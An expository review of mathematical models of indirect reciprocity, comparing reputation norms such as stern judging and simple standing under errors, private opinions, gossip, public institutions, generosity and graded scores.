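Real observers may excuse the same act on one day and condemn it on another. Murase and Hilbe therefore studied stochastic norms, which give each act a probability of earning a good reputation. One of their examples is a variant of consistent standing with three adjustable probabilities:

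- p₁ is the chance that a good donor who refuses a good recipient stays good.
- p₂ is the chance that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.
- p₃ is the chance that a bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good.

When errors are rare, this norm is stable and fully cooperative if p₁ is below 1, p₂ + p₃ is greater than 1, and b/c is greater than both 1 and p₃/(1 − p₁).

The condition on p₂ + p₃ ensures that bad reputations die out. Someone with a bad reputation recovers at a rate of p₃ when she acts as a donor. As a recipient, she passes a bad reputation on to those who refuse her at a rate of 1 − p₂. The number of bad reputations shrinks only if p₃ is greater than 1 − p₂. Image scoring is on the boundary, because helping always restores a good reputation (p₃ = 1) and justified refusal always destroys one (p₂ = 0). That is why accidental bad scores accumulated in the earlier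 example.

A wide range of norms falls within this boundary. For example, Murase and Hilbe's norm supports full cooperation whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, even if observers overlook 30% of unjustified refusals, accept only half of the justified ones, and restore a good reputation to 70% of bad donors who help. So observers don't always have to excuse Ann for refusing Bob, as long as they do so often enough and she can regain a good reputation without too much difficulty.

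Murase and Hilbe also let observers change their opinion of the recipient. For example, a norm can restore Bob's good reputation once somebody has refused to help him. Under the ordinary leading eight, one mistaken bad reputation leads to one refusal on average before it is corrected. If being refused also restores a good reputation, the average falls to half a refusal. But a bad reputation that disappears so quickly is less of a deterrent. A good reputation is then worth only half of b, so the norm is stable only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Murase and Hilbe found that, throughout the norms they studied, those that correct mistakes faster need larger benefits to keep defectors out.

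### Groups with one bad member

In the donation game, Ann can refuse Bob without affecting anyone else. That is often impossible in a group, where people contribute to something they all share. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends third-order norms to such cases. Players meet in groups of three, and each can pay 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor R and divided equally among all three, whether or not they paid in. With R = 2, a contribution returns two thirds to the contributor and gives two thirds to each of the others.

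Wei and colleagues found that the most successful norms for three players follow a principle they summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both of the others are good, and a good player withholds even if only one of them is bad. These requirements fix 5 of the 12 entries in a three-player assessment rule. The other 7 can take either value, which gives 128 norms. With two players, the same principle yields the leading eight.

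Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl are in one group, with R = 2, and Ann and Carl are both good. If everyone contributed, each would gain 1. Under the rule, Ann and Carl withhold because Bob has a bad reputation, while Bob sees two good partners and contributes to restore it. Bob loses one third, and Ann and Carl gain two thirds each. Compared with full cooperation, Bob is four thirds worse off, and Ann and Carl are each one third worse off, although neither has done anything wrong.

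This strictness is most valuable when cooperation brings little profit. With R = 2 and 2% errors, Wei and colleagues found 656 stable norms with some cooperation, and the 128 were the most cooperative of these. At R = 1.1, only the 128 remained stable, and at R = 1.02, only 24 of those did.

In the pairwise model, a population always returns to the same long-run share of good reputations, however many people start out bad. But under 12 of the 128 group norms, the population recovers only if the share of good reputations is above a tipping point. Otherwise, nearly everybody ends up with a bad reputation and stops contributing. These norms make it hard or impossible for bad players to redeem themselves unless they are grouped with good partners, which rarely happens once good players are scarce.

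Wei and colleagues demonstrated the trap with observers who wrongly assigned a bad reputation 5% of the time and a good one only 0.01% of the time. The trap disappeared when the first error was not much more common than the second. An undeserved good reputation makes defectors harder to identify, but when almost everyone has a bad reputation, others can restore their own by helping the person who has a good one.

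## How one wrong judgement spreads

Suppose everyone is a discriminator with a good reputation. Ben helps somebody, but the observer makes an assessment error and marks him as bad. The damage depends on the assessment rule, and even more on whether other people share the observer's opinion.

### One shared record

With a shared record, everyone believes the false entry. Dan meets Ben, sees his bad reputation and refuses to help him. Under simple standing and stern judging, Dan stays good because everyone agrees that Ben was bad. Ben has lost 5 for no reason, but the next time he is a donor he will help someone with a good reputation and become good again, so the mistake harms only him.

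Under image scoring and shunning, Dan gets a bad reputation for refusing to help Ben. On average, each bad reputation leads to one more before it is cleared, as happened when image scorers accidentally failed to help.

The long-run share of people with a good reputation, h, follows from these steps. A donor meets a good recipient with probability h and a bad one with probability 1 − h, so

h = h · (chance of being judged good after meeting a good recipient) + (1 − h) · (chance of being judged good after meeting a bad one)

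Suppose observers make assessment errors 2% of the time and donors always help when they mean to. A donor who meets a good recipient helps, and observers judge him good with probability 0.98 under all four rules. Under simple standing and stern judging, refusing to help a bad recipient also counts as good, so a donor who meets one is judged good with probability 0.98 too, and h is 98%. The other 2% are people whose latest act an observer misjudged.

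Under image scoring and shunning, a donor who refuses a bad recipient gets a good reputation only by mistake, with probability 0.02. The equation becomes h = 0.98h + 0.02(1 − h), which gives 50%. In effect, each donor inherits the recipient's reputation, except that the observer reverses it 2% of the time. Reversals are equally likely in both directions, so the population ends up evenly split. An error rate of one in a thousand would lead to the same split, only more slowly. (The share doesn't fall to zero, as it did with failed attempts to help, because assessment errors also give some people good reputations they haven't earned.)

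### Private opinions

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates what changes when people keep their own opinions. Suppose three people, Ben, Cora and Dan, think well of each other. Ben helps Cora, but Dan mistakenly judges Ben to be bad. When Dan later meets Ben, he refuses to help him. Dan thinks his refusal is justified, but Ben and Cora see him refuse a good person, so they both judge him to be bad. Dan's mistake has led to three bad opinions, even though he followed the norm correctly after that.

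The mistake can also be the observer's. If Cora wrongly thinks that Ben is bad and sees Dan help him, her opinion of Dan depends on the rule. The table shows how she judges Dan in each case, assuming that Dan helps Ben if he thinks Ben is good and refuses if he doesn't.

| Assessment rule | Both think Ben good, Dan helps | Only Dan thinks Ben good, Dan helps | Only Cora thinks Ben good, Dan refuses | Both think Ben bad, Dan refuses |
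|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Image scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, give an equation for the long-run share of good opinions when only one randomly chosen person observes each act. They call this the solitary observation model. Since no two people form their opinion of Ben from the same act, Dan's opinion of Ben gives no clue to Cora's. Both think well of him with probability h², only Dan does with probability h(1 − h), only Cora does with the same probability, and neither does with probability (1 − h)². So

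h = h² · GG + h(1 − h) · (GB + BG) + (1 − h)² · BB

The four two-letter terms are Cora's chances of judging Dan good in the four columns of the table, from left to right. The first letter is Dan's opinion of Ben and the second is Cora's. With a 2% assessment error rate, each term is 0.98 where the table has "Good" and 0.02 where it has "Bad".

For simple standing, only BG is 0.02, and the equation reduces to h = 0.98 − 0.96h(1 − h), which gives h = 87.5%. The next table compares this with the other rules and adds the case in which everyone observes every act but judges it independently. The figures for that case come from formulas in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*.

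| Assessment rule | Shared record | Private opinions, one observer per act | Private opinions, everyone observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 98% | 87.5% | 96% |
| Stern judging | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 2% | 2% |

Under simple standing with one observer per act, an error rate of 2% leaves 12.5% of opinions bad. A new bad opinion arises whenever the donor thinks badly of the recipient and the observer doesn't. If x is the share of bad opinions, this happens with probability x(1 − x), which is almost x when x is small, so bad opinions nearly replace themselves. The shortfall is x², the probability that the observer shares the donor's bad opinion and excuses the refusal. The share rises until x² roughly matches the rate at which errors create new bad opinions. Cutting the error rate to a quarter, from 2% to 0.5%, therefore only about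 halves the share of bad opinions, from 12.5% to 6.6%.

Simple standing does better when everyone observes, because nearly everyone comes to think badly of a person at the same time. If everyone sees Dan refuse Ben, they all think badly of Dan, so the next donor can refuse Dan without blame and the chain of bad reputations stops. If only Cora sees it, she will refuse Dan in front of somebody who still thinks well of him, and get a bad reputation herself.

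Under stern judging, Cora approves of Dan only if they agree about Ben. Once half of all opinions are good and people hold them independently, two people agree half the time, so half of the new opinions are good too. Under shunning, Cora approves only if she and Dan both think well of Ben. As good opinions become rarer, this almost never happens, and nearly all of the 2% of opinions that are still good come from observers who meant to mark someone as bad but marked them as good by mistake. Image scoring stays at 50% because Cora ignores her own opinion of Ben, so whether she and Dan agree about him makes no difference.

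Two populations can both average 50% good opinions and still be very different. By Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas, when everyone observes every act under image scoring, half the people are good in the eyes of 98% of the others, and the other half are good in the eyes of only 2%. People largely agree about who is good, but half of them get almost no help. Under stern judging, everybody is good in the eyes of about half the population, so a good opinion carries no information about the person.

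Under simple standing, most people are respected, but almost everyone condemns a small minority. With 2% errors, about 96% of people have a good reputation with 98% of the others, while about 2% have a good reputation with only 4%. Most of this minority, like Dan, refused to help someone whom only they thought bad. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki point out that these people have a worse reputation than anybody has under stern judging, although simple standing is the more lenient rule. They usually leave the minority soon, since they can do so by helping anyone the next time they are donors.

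### Why stern judging always ends at one half

Uchida and Sasaki (2013) proved in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* that stern judging collapses even when acts have more than one observer. In a very large population, the long-run share of good opinions is exactly one half if observers misjudge or miss any acts, however few. If everyone sees every act and nobody misjudges one, the share is 1/(1 + e), where e is the chance that an attempt to help fails. For e = 0.05, the share is about 95%.

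In another simulation, 100 people all began with good opinions of each other. Each person saw 99% of the acts and misjudged 1% of those. After 50 acts, people still agreed almost completely about who was good. After 5,000 acts, or about 50 per person, their opinions looked random.

Uchida and Sasaki explain that stern judging cannot repair a disagreement. If Cora thinks Ben is good and Eve thinks he is bad, they will disagree about the next donor who meets him, whether the donor helps him or not. They can agree about Ben again once he deals with somebody they agree about, but by then they may well disagree about somebody who dealt with him.

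The rate at which two observers drift apart is easy to calculate. Let d be the share of people they disagree about, and suppose they both see every act and each misjudge 2% of them. They disagree about a donor if they disagreed about the recipient, unless exactly one of them makes an error. If they agreed about the recipient, they disagree about the donor only when exactly one of them errs. That has a probability of 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.039, so

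next round's d = d + 0.039 · (1 − 2d)

If everyone acts as a donor once per round, Cora and Eve disagree about 4% of people after one round, 28% after 10 and 46% after 30. The error rate affects only how quickly their disagreement approaches 50%.

Under simple standing, Cora and Eve would disagree about the donor only if he refused to help Ben, and refusals are uncommon when most people think well of each other.

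### How long one disagreement lasts

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) extended the question to all of the leading eight. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), gives the fullest account of that work and includes proofs of how long a population takes to recover from a single disagreement. The proofs start from a population in which everybody thinks well of everybody, except that Dan thinks Ben is bad. From then on, everyone sees every act and nobody makes another mistake. In each round, one random donor meets one random recipient.

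Under simple standing, the disagreement nearly always ends the next time Ben is a donor, because he helps whoever he meets and Dan approves even if he thinks badly of the recipient. Recovery takes about 50 rounds in a population of 50, and the time grows in proportion to the population. Standing, L4 and staying recover about as quickly. L4 and staying can in principle fail to recover, but the chance is negligible in a population of 50.

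Under stern judging, Dan will also think badly of anyone who helps Ben in the meantime, and of anyone who helps those people. If Dan himself meets Ben and refuses, everyone else will think badly of Dan. Schmid shows that the average time to recovery, when recovery happens, is

N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) − N

rounds for a population of N. That is about 175 rounds for 50 people and 976 for 200. Judging takes equally long. Consistent standing and L5 always recover, but they also slow down disproportionately as the population grows.

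With probability 1/N, a population that uses the stern judging or judging norm never recovers, and ends up with Dan thinking everyone else is bad and everyone else thinking he is bad. Under stern judging, every later act confirms these opinions. When the others help each other, Dan sees them helping bad people. When he refuses to help them, they see him refusing good people. When they refuse to help him, they approve of each other for it, but he disapproves because he thinks he is good.

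The norms that recover quickly are the four that let a good donor help a bad recipient and stay good. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) found the same distinction by a different method in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*. They let reputations and help take any value between 0 and 1, and asked whether small doubts grow or shrink. Suppose everybody's opinion of everybody else is 1% below perfect. Donors then give slightly less than full help, which lowers observers' opinions of them by 1%. Under stern judging, observers take off another 1% because the donors helped somebody slightly doubtful, so the doubt doubles each time people reassess each other. Under simple standing, there is no second deduction and the doubt stays at 1%, so whether it eventually fades depends on smaller effects that the calculation leaves out.

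Real populations keep making new errors while they recover from old ones. If 50 people watch each act and each misjudges 2% of what they see, they make one new mistake per round on average. If a norm takes 175 rounds to clear one disagreement, they will make about 175 more mistakes in that time.

### Missed acts and careless observers

People can come to disagree without anyone misjudging anything. Suppose Ada means to help somebody and fails, and 99 out of 100 people see it. They mark her as bad, as the norm requires, but the one person who missed it still thinks she is good. This is why missing a few acts is enough to make stern judging fail in Uchida and Sasaki's model, even without assessment errors.

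*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) uses "incomplete observation" to mean that observers see a donor's act only some of the time. With a shared record, this need not do much harm. Suppose observers see half of all acts, and an unseen act leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. If Ada refuses to help, she is half as likely to lose her good reputation. But if she loses it, she will take twice as long to regain it, because observers will also miss half of her later good deeds. If she expects to keep playing for a long time, a good reputation is therefore worth 10 to her instead of 5, and helping still gains her 5 on average. The long-run share of good reputations also stays the same, because missed acts only make reputations change less often.

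When opinions are private, missed acts matter because they leave people with less shared experience. Under simple standing with 2% errors, the share of good opinions falls from 96% when everyone sees every act to 87.5% when only one person does. Observers may also see an act without knowing enough to judge it. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, note that earlier models had allowed for donors, but not observers, who didn't know a recipient's reputation. Under a second-order norm, such observers can't judge a refusal unless the norm also specifies what to assume about strangers.

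So far everyone has been equally prone to error. Now suppose that Cora misjudges 10% of the acts she sees and everyone else misjudges 2%, under simple standing with one observer per act. By Murase and Hilbe's equations, Cora will think well of about 82% of people, while everyone else thinks well of 87.5%. She refuses to help more often, usually in front of people who think well of the person she is refusing, so only about 83% of people think well of her. With b = 5 and c = 1, her payoff falls by about 5%, because what she saves by refusing makes up for only about a quarter of the help she loses. Simple standing therefore gives people some reason to judge carefully, although the people Cora wrongly refuses also lose help because of her mistakes.

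Under stern judging with private opinions, Cora loses nothing by being careless, because half the population thinks well of her however accurate she is. A shared record doesn't penalise her either. If it contains only her reports, 10% of people will have an undeserved bad reputation at any time under simple standing or stern judging, but everyone will believe those reports, so her own refusals will always look justified.

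### Which norms survive competition

The norms also have to compete successfully against people who always help or never help. Hilbe and colleagues simulated this competition for each of the leading eight in a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor did, and everybody else had a 90% chance of seeing it. Each observer mistook help for refusal, or refusal for help, 5% of the time. Players tended to copy others who earned more, and very occasionally switched to a random strategy.

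To find out what followers of each norm thought of others, they also simulated fixed populations of 30 followers, 30 unconditional helpers and 30 defectors. The table combines both sets of results, as Schmid reports them.

| Norm | Followers' good opinions of each other | Followers' good opinions of defectors | Average share of followers when strategies compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 88% | 8% | 30% |
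| L2, consistent standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8, judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Simple standing does well on the first measure and almost disappears on the last. Like L4, L5 and stern judging, it lets a bad donor become good by refusing to help a bad recipient. Defectors do this whenever they meet each other, so the more of them there are, the more easily they get good reputations and the harder it is for a few followers of the norm to displace them. Under all four norms, defectors made up more than 99% of the population on average.

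The 50% figure for judging is misleading. Followers of judging end up thinking that everyone is bad and help nobody, so they earn the same as defectors, and the sizes of the two groups drift at random.

The standing and staying norms recognise defectors much more reliably, but unconditional helpers can displace the players who follow them, and defectors can then displace the helpers. Nowak and Sigmund saw the same cycle under image scoring. Both norms did better when players switched strategies at random more often, in roughly 1% to 10% of updates, because followers and unconditional helpers could then coexist for long periods.

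Consistent standing was the only norm to dominate its population, but it didn't produce full cooperation because its followers think well of only about half of each other. When Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of acts that people saw, the average rate of help with consistent standing rarely exceeded 65%. Consistent standing resisted both defectors and unconditional helpers when the benefit was between 1.5 and 5 times the cost, but they found a challenger that could invade it throughout that range. The challenger differs from consistent standing only in judging a good donor bad for refusing to help a bad recipient.

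Fujimoto and Ohtsuki answered a similar question mathematically for the 16 second-order assessment rules. In their model, everyone sees every act and judges it independently, and all players are discriminators. They checked whether a few newcomers using any of the other 15 rules could earn more than the residents. Only simple standing, shunning, and a rule under which everybody is judged bad can be evolutionarily stable. The other 13, including stern judging, never are. People who judge everybody bad help only by mistake, and no newcomer can do better among them at any benefit or error rate. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range of conditions, and it produces very little help because nearly everyone has a bad reputation.

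Simple standing is therefore the only one of the 16 rules that can be stable and keep most people helping. At an error rate of 10%, it is stable when the benefit is 3 times the cost. Image scoring can invade when the benefit is at most 1.1 times the cost, and a rule under which everybody counts as good can invade when the benefit is at least 20 times the cost. The stable range is wider when errors are rarer.

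Those challengers still discriminated, because even a player who meant to call everybody good sometimes marked somebody as bad by mistake and refused to help them. Murase and Hilbe considered challengers who judge by simple standing but help even people they think are bad. When errors are rare and everyone sees every act, simple standing resists these challengers only if the benefit of helping is less than about twice the cost.

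The limit is two because about half of a player's bad opinions are her own mistakes. With 2% errors, she thinks badly of about 4% of people. Nearly everyone else also thinks badly of half of them, and refusing to help those people does her reputation no harm. She alone has misjudged the other half, and if she refuses to help one of them, she loses a good reputation worth b. She can't tell the two groups apart, so helping someone she thinks is bad costs c and saves her b half the time. This is worthwhile whenever b is greater than 2c. With b = 5 and c = 1, she does better by helping everyone, and unconditional helpers can again become common enough for defectors to exploit.

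## Gossip, shared records and leniency as remedies for disagreement

Private assessment often fails because each person has to guess what others think. In their 2024 work on opinion synchronization, Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative second-order norm is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent, meaning that one person's opinion of Bob gives no clue to anyone else's.

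Suppose Alice has to decide whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will judge her by whether she helps and by what he thinks of Bob. If opinions are independent, she can't infer Charlie's view of Bob from her own, so helping improves her prospects by the same amount whether she thinks Bob is good or bad. She should therefore help in both cases or refuse in both. A discriminator helps in only one case, so one of those decisions must be a mistake.

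Whether Alice should help everybody or nobody depends on the norm. Suppose that helping gives the recipient b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the donor, that 2% of assessments are wrong, and that each act has one observer. Under simple standing, 87.5% of opinions are good, and helping raises Alice's chance of a good reputation with the observer, Charlie, by 0.875 × 0.96 = 0.84. That increase is worth 0.84 × 5 = 4.2 to her, more than the 1 she gives up, so she should help everybody. Under stern judging, Charlie is as likely to condemn her for helping as to approve, so she should help nobody.

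The only exception is a tie, where the reputation gained by helping is worth exactly what the helper gives up. Discriminating then does only as well as any other strategy, so others can spread by drift. Murase and Hilbe add that if residents help, say, 80% of the time, nobody can tell them apart from a newcomer who helps 80% of recipients at random. The proof doesn't rule out stable mixtures of strategies. In simulations with private assessment, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) found a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers (*Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*).

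### How much agreement is enough

Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by h_G, the chance that Charlie thinks Bob is good, given that Alice does. h_G equals h, the overall share of good opinions, if opinions are independent, and rises to 1 with a shared record.

Under stern judging, if Alice thinks Bob is good and Charlie agrees, helping raises her chance of a good reputation by 0.96. If Charlie disagrees, helping lowers it by 0.96. She should help only if

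5 × 0.96 × (h_G − (1 − h_G)) > 1

which requires h_G to be above about 0.60. For other values, the threshold is 1/2 + c/[2b(1 − 2m)], where m is the rate of assessment errors. This much agreement makes the norm stable, but it doesn't produce much help. At the threshold, only about 56% of opinions are good. With h_G at 0.9, the figure is 82%.

Simple standing needs far more agreement at these stakes. Alice's choice is difficult when she thinks Bob is bad. If she refuses to help him, she keeps her good reputation with Charlie only if he also thinks Bob is bad, whereas helping is safe either way. She should refuse only if the chance that Charlie thinks well of Bob is less than about 21%. By Murase and Hilbe's equations, that requires h_G to be above 0.995. When everyone sees every act, simple standing produces an h_G of about 0.98, which is why it resisted unconditional helpers only when the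 benefit was less than about twice the cost. Stern judging can survive with much less agreement, but with private opinions it produces an h_G of only 0.5.

Murase and Hilbe considered only newcomers who act differently from the residents, so a norm that reaches these thresholds could still be open to invasion by newcomers who judge differently. They also suggest that the difficulty of keeping opinions aligned may limit the size of groups that can cooperate through reputation.

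### Gossip

*A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) calculates how much gossip is needed to make stern judging stable. In the model, each person first judges each donor privately, based on a randomly chosen act. People then gossip, and the cycle repeats.

In the peer-to-peer version, everyone picks a random person in each round of gossip and adopts that person's opinion of Bob, then does the same for everybody else they know. In a population of N, two people pick the same informant with probability 1/N, and then they are certain to agree. After T rounds, disagreement has fallen to e^(−T/N) of its original level.

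In the single-source version, one randomly chosen person supplies all the gossip. Everyone else adopts the source's opinion with probability Q and otherwise keeps their own. Two people both adopt it with probability Q², so disagreement falls to 1 − Q² times its original level. The two kinds of gossip have the same effect when they reduce disagreement by the same fraction.

The table gives the critical amount of gossip under stern judging, from Kawakatsu and colleagues' formula, with 2% assessment errors and 2% execution errors.

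| Benefit divided by cost | Rounds of peer-to-peer gossip among 100 people | Chance of consulting a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51 | 63% |
| 2 | 34 | 54% |
| 5 | 12 | 33% |
| 10 | 6 | 24% |

In each of the twelve rounds, everybody asks somebody about everybody else, so each person hears about 1,200 opinions for every 100 private judgements. The number of rounds needed also grows in proportion to the population, because two people in a large population rarely pick the same informant. By contrast, the required chance of consulting a single source stays the same at any population size. Peer-to-peer gossip therefore looks practical mainly in small communities.

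More gossip also leads to more help. With b = 5 and c = 1, about 56% of opinions are good at the critical amount of gossip, 70% after 40 rounds and 90% after 100, compared with 96% under a shared record. According to Murase and Hilbe's equations, under simple standing with the same b and c, discriminators can resist unconditional helpers only after about 154 rounds.

Gossip also has to travel between groups. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) modelled a population divided into groups, with the members of each group sharing the same view of everyone's reputation. As the number of groups grows, the result approaches that of fully private opinions, and under stern judging each person again has a good reputation with half the population. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* warns that some social networks may produce high cooperation within subgroups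 and conflict between them.

All this assumes that people repeat what they hear correctly. Kawakatsu and colleagues also model gossip that sometimes leaves listeners with the opposite opinion. If the distortion is equally likely in both directions, people need to gossip for longer, and even endless gossip no longer brings full agreement. Distortion in one direction is less harmful and can even help. When people tend to turn bad reports into good ones, less gossip is needed. Under stern judging with a lot of distortion, a slight tendency to turn good reports into bad ones makes cooperation harder to sustain, but a strong tendency makes it easier, because people then agree more about who is bad. Under simple standing and shunning, strengthening this tendency always makes it harder to keep defectors out.

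In that model everybody has the same bias, so nobody spreads lies for private advantage. Kawakatsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which dishonest gossipers sometimes did better than honest ones, although dishonesty tended to undermine cooperation. Another study is titled *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*. Listeners also need to interpret a report the same way. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), cooperation among language-model agents dropped sharply when they exchanged ones and zeros without a convention about which meant good.

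### Judging from the donor's point of view

Charlie can also judge Alice fairly without changing his mind about Bob. If he sees her refuse to help Bob, he can judge her by her opinion of Bob instead of his own. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin called this empathy in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (2019) and found that it promotes cooperation by reducing unjustified refusals. They also found that the norms usually considered best depend on high levels of empathy, and that other norms do better in populations without it.

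Kawakatsu and colleagues show that empathy has the same mathematical effect as single-source gossip. If observers take the donor's viewpoint with probability E, E takes the place of Q². With b = 5 and c = 1, stern judging therefore becomes stable once observers do this about 11% of the time.

But observers can't see what a donor thinks. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin note in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021) that taking another person's viewpoint requires mental effort, that people sometimes guess it wrong, and that donors can exploit observers who try. For example, Alice could refuse everyone and say each time that she thought the recipient was bad. An observer who always believed her would judge her good under both stern judging and simple standing.

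### An institution that publishes reputations

In the same work, Radzvilavicius and colleagues examine a more centralised solution, in which an institution of one or more members judges everybody and publishes a single reputation for each person. A strict institution calls someone good only if all its members do, while a tolerant one needs only one member's approval.

An institution with a single member is equivalent to the shared record of earlier sections, under which image scoring and shunning left half the population with bad reputations. Suppose instead that two members each look at a different act by the same donor and each misjudges 2% of acts, and that the institution is tolerant, meaning it calls the donor good if either member approves. Then fewer than one discriminator in a thousand has a bad reputation under either norm, because both members would have to disapprove. A defector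 still gets a bad reputation about 96% of the time. In simulations with 50 people, two members were usually enough for high cooperation. Tolerant institutions with at least two members achieved it under both image scoring and shunning. Strict institutions worked best under stern judging and simple standing, where bad reputations don't spread through justified refusals.

Those simulations included only discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors, so they did not reveal a weakness of tolerance. Suppose Alice refuses one good recipient in ten. Ignoring errors, both members see a refusal only 1% of the time. With b = 5 and c = 1, she saves 0.1 per round by helping less and loses 0.05 in help from others, so she does better than someone who always helps good recipients.

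People also have to accept the institution's verdicts over their own. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that this habit can often spread from a single follower, because followers stop refusing to help people whom others consider good. Once everybody has the habit, people who rely on their own judgement can't displace it. It is generally less likely to spread where people already take each other's viewpoint, since they gain less from it.

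Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, asked how much such an institution could cost. With b = 5, c = 1 and a single member who misjudges 2% of acts, discriminators who use stern judging earn 3.92 each per interaction. With private opinions, they earn nothing, because defectors take over. A rational person would therefore pay a tax of up to 3.92, though a tax that high would take the whole gain from cooperation. The maximum would be lower if gossip could already sustain some cooperation.

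Everyone would prefer that others paid the institution's tax. Kessinger and Plotkin propose auditing people at random and giving a bad reputation to anyone who hasn't paid, so that discriminators refuse to help them. To deter discriminators from evading the tax, the chance of an audit in each round must be greater than the tax divided by the maximum tax. For example, a tax of 0.98 is a quarter of the maximum, so the chance of an audit must be more than a quarter. The institution's members also need to be audited, because they may take bribes in exchange for good reputations.

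### Leniency in judging and in acting

If mistakes give too many people bad reputations, an obvious remedy is to be more forgiving. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested two ways to do this. With assessment generosity, observers sometimes rate a donor as good who would be bad under the norm. With action generosity, donors sometimes help when they should refuse under the norm.

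The table shows results for the standing norm in a population with equal numbers of followers, unconditional helpers and defectors. Observers misperceived 5% of acts, and generous people were lenient 5% of the time.

| | Followers' bad opinions of each other | Followers' good opinions of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| No generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Assessment generosity | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Action generosity | 10.9% | 7.4% |

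Lenient judgements made followers think worse of each other. If Charlie privately forgives a defector, he will later help her in front of people who still think she is bad, and he will think badly of anyone who refuses to help her. His leniency has the same effect as a mistake because it creates a hidden disagreement. If he helps her without changing his opinion of her, he avoids this, since all observers can see that he helped.

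Neither kind of generosity helped much when strategies competed. Defectors made up 65.8% of the population on average when followers of standing weren't generous, 67.0% with action generosity and 78.6% with assessment generosity. Only the staying norm benefited. Its share rose from 24.3% to 27.4% with action generosity, but defectors remained more common.

Generosity is more useful under image scoring, where helping someone with a bad reputation never harms the donor's own. In a version called generous scoring, discriminators help bad recipients just often enough that the gain from a good reputation exactly equals what a donor gives up by helping to earn it. This equality is the exact tie that Murase and Hilbe's proof allows. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% assessment errors, discriminators must help bad recipients about 79% of the time to achieve it.

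### Graded scores

A less disruptive way to forgive mistakes is to give each one less weight. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the labels good and bad with a score from −5 to +5. Observers still judge each act by one of the leading eight norms, but they add one point for a favourable judgement and subtract one for an unfavourable judgement. They treat anyone with a score of 0 or more as good.

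If Charlie gives Bob a score of 5, Charlie will refuse to help him only after disapproving of him six times in a row. Bob's next good deed will usually reverse the effect of a single mistake. A population of 50 that uses stern judging takes about 65 rounds to recover from one disagreement with graded scores (from −3 to +3), compared with about 175 when reputations are only good or bad.

Schmid and colleagues then let each norm compete with unconditional helpers and defectors, with 5% perception errors and each act visible to 90% of observers. Followers of standing, consistent standing and staying each made up more than 80% of their populations, and the rate of help was close to 90%. The rate of help stayed above 80% when errors rose to 10%. The judging norm also did much better than before, and its followers made up almost 70% of their population.

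The other four norms, including stern judging and simple standing, still lost to defectors, even though their followers now thought well of each other. These four are the ones that let defectors improve their reputations by refusing to help each other. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a condition to those that define the leading eight: a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient must not earn a good judgement.

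Scores that change slowly also protect defectors. A defector who starts with a score of 5 can refuse five good recipients and still receive help. Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of possible scores, and the share of consistent standing's followers fell from 89% with two scores to 46% with three. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' continuous model, cooperation needs a larger benefit to be stable if reputations respond less to new behaviour.

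Murase and Hilbe extend the proof about independent opinions to finer scales, so it also applies to graded scores. Graded scores work in these simulations because most people see the same acts, so errors and missed acts create fewer lasting differences between their opinions.

### When everyone shares the mistake

Observers can agree on reputations that are bad or undeserved. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, measure agreement separately from average reputation. Suppose 60% of all opinions are good. Two observers agree least often, 52% of the time, when each person is good in the eyes of 60% of the others. They always agree when the same 60% of people are good in everyone's eyes and the other 40%, whom Krellner and Han call the "unlucky" group, are bad in everyone's. Discriminators then never help the unlucky group. Krellner and Han found that greater agreement can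 raise or lower average reputations, depending on the norm.

Sharing opinions also concentrates the initial harm from errors on a few people. Suppose 100 people each need help once, the benefit b of receiving help is 5, and 2% of judgements are wrongly bad. If everyone judges separately, each person loses 0.1 on average, because two potential donors in a hundred would refuse. With a shared record, two people lose 5 each and the others lose nothing. The total initial loss is 10 either way, but separate opinions cause further losses as disagreements spread, which is the reason to share them.

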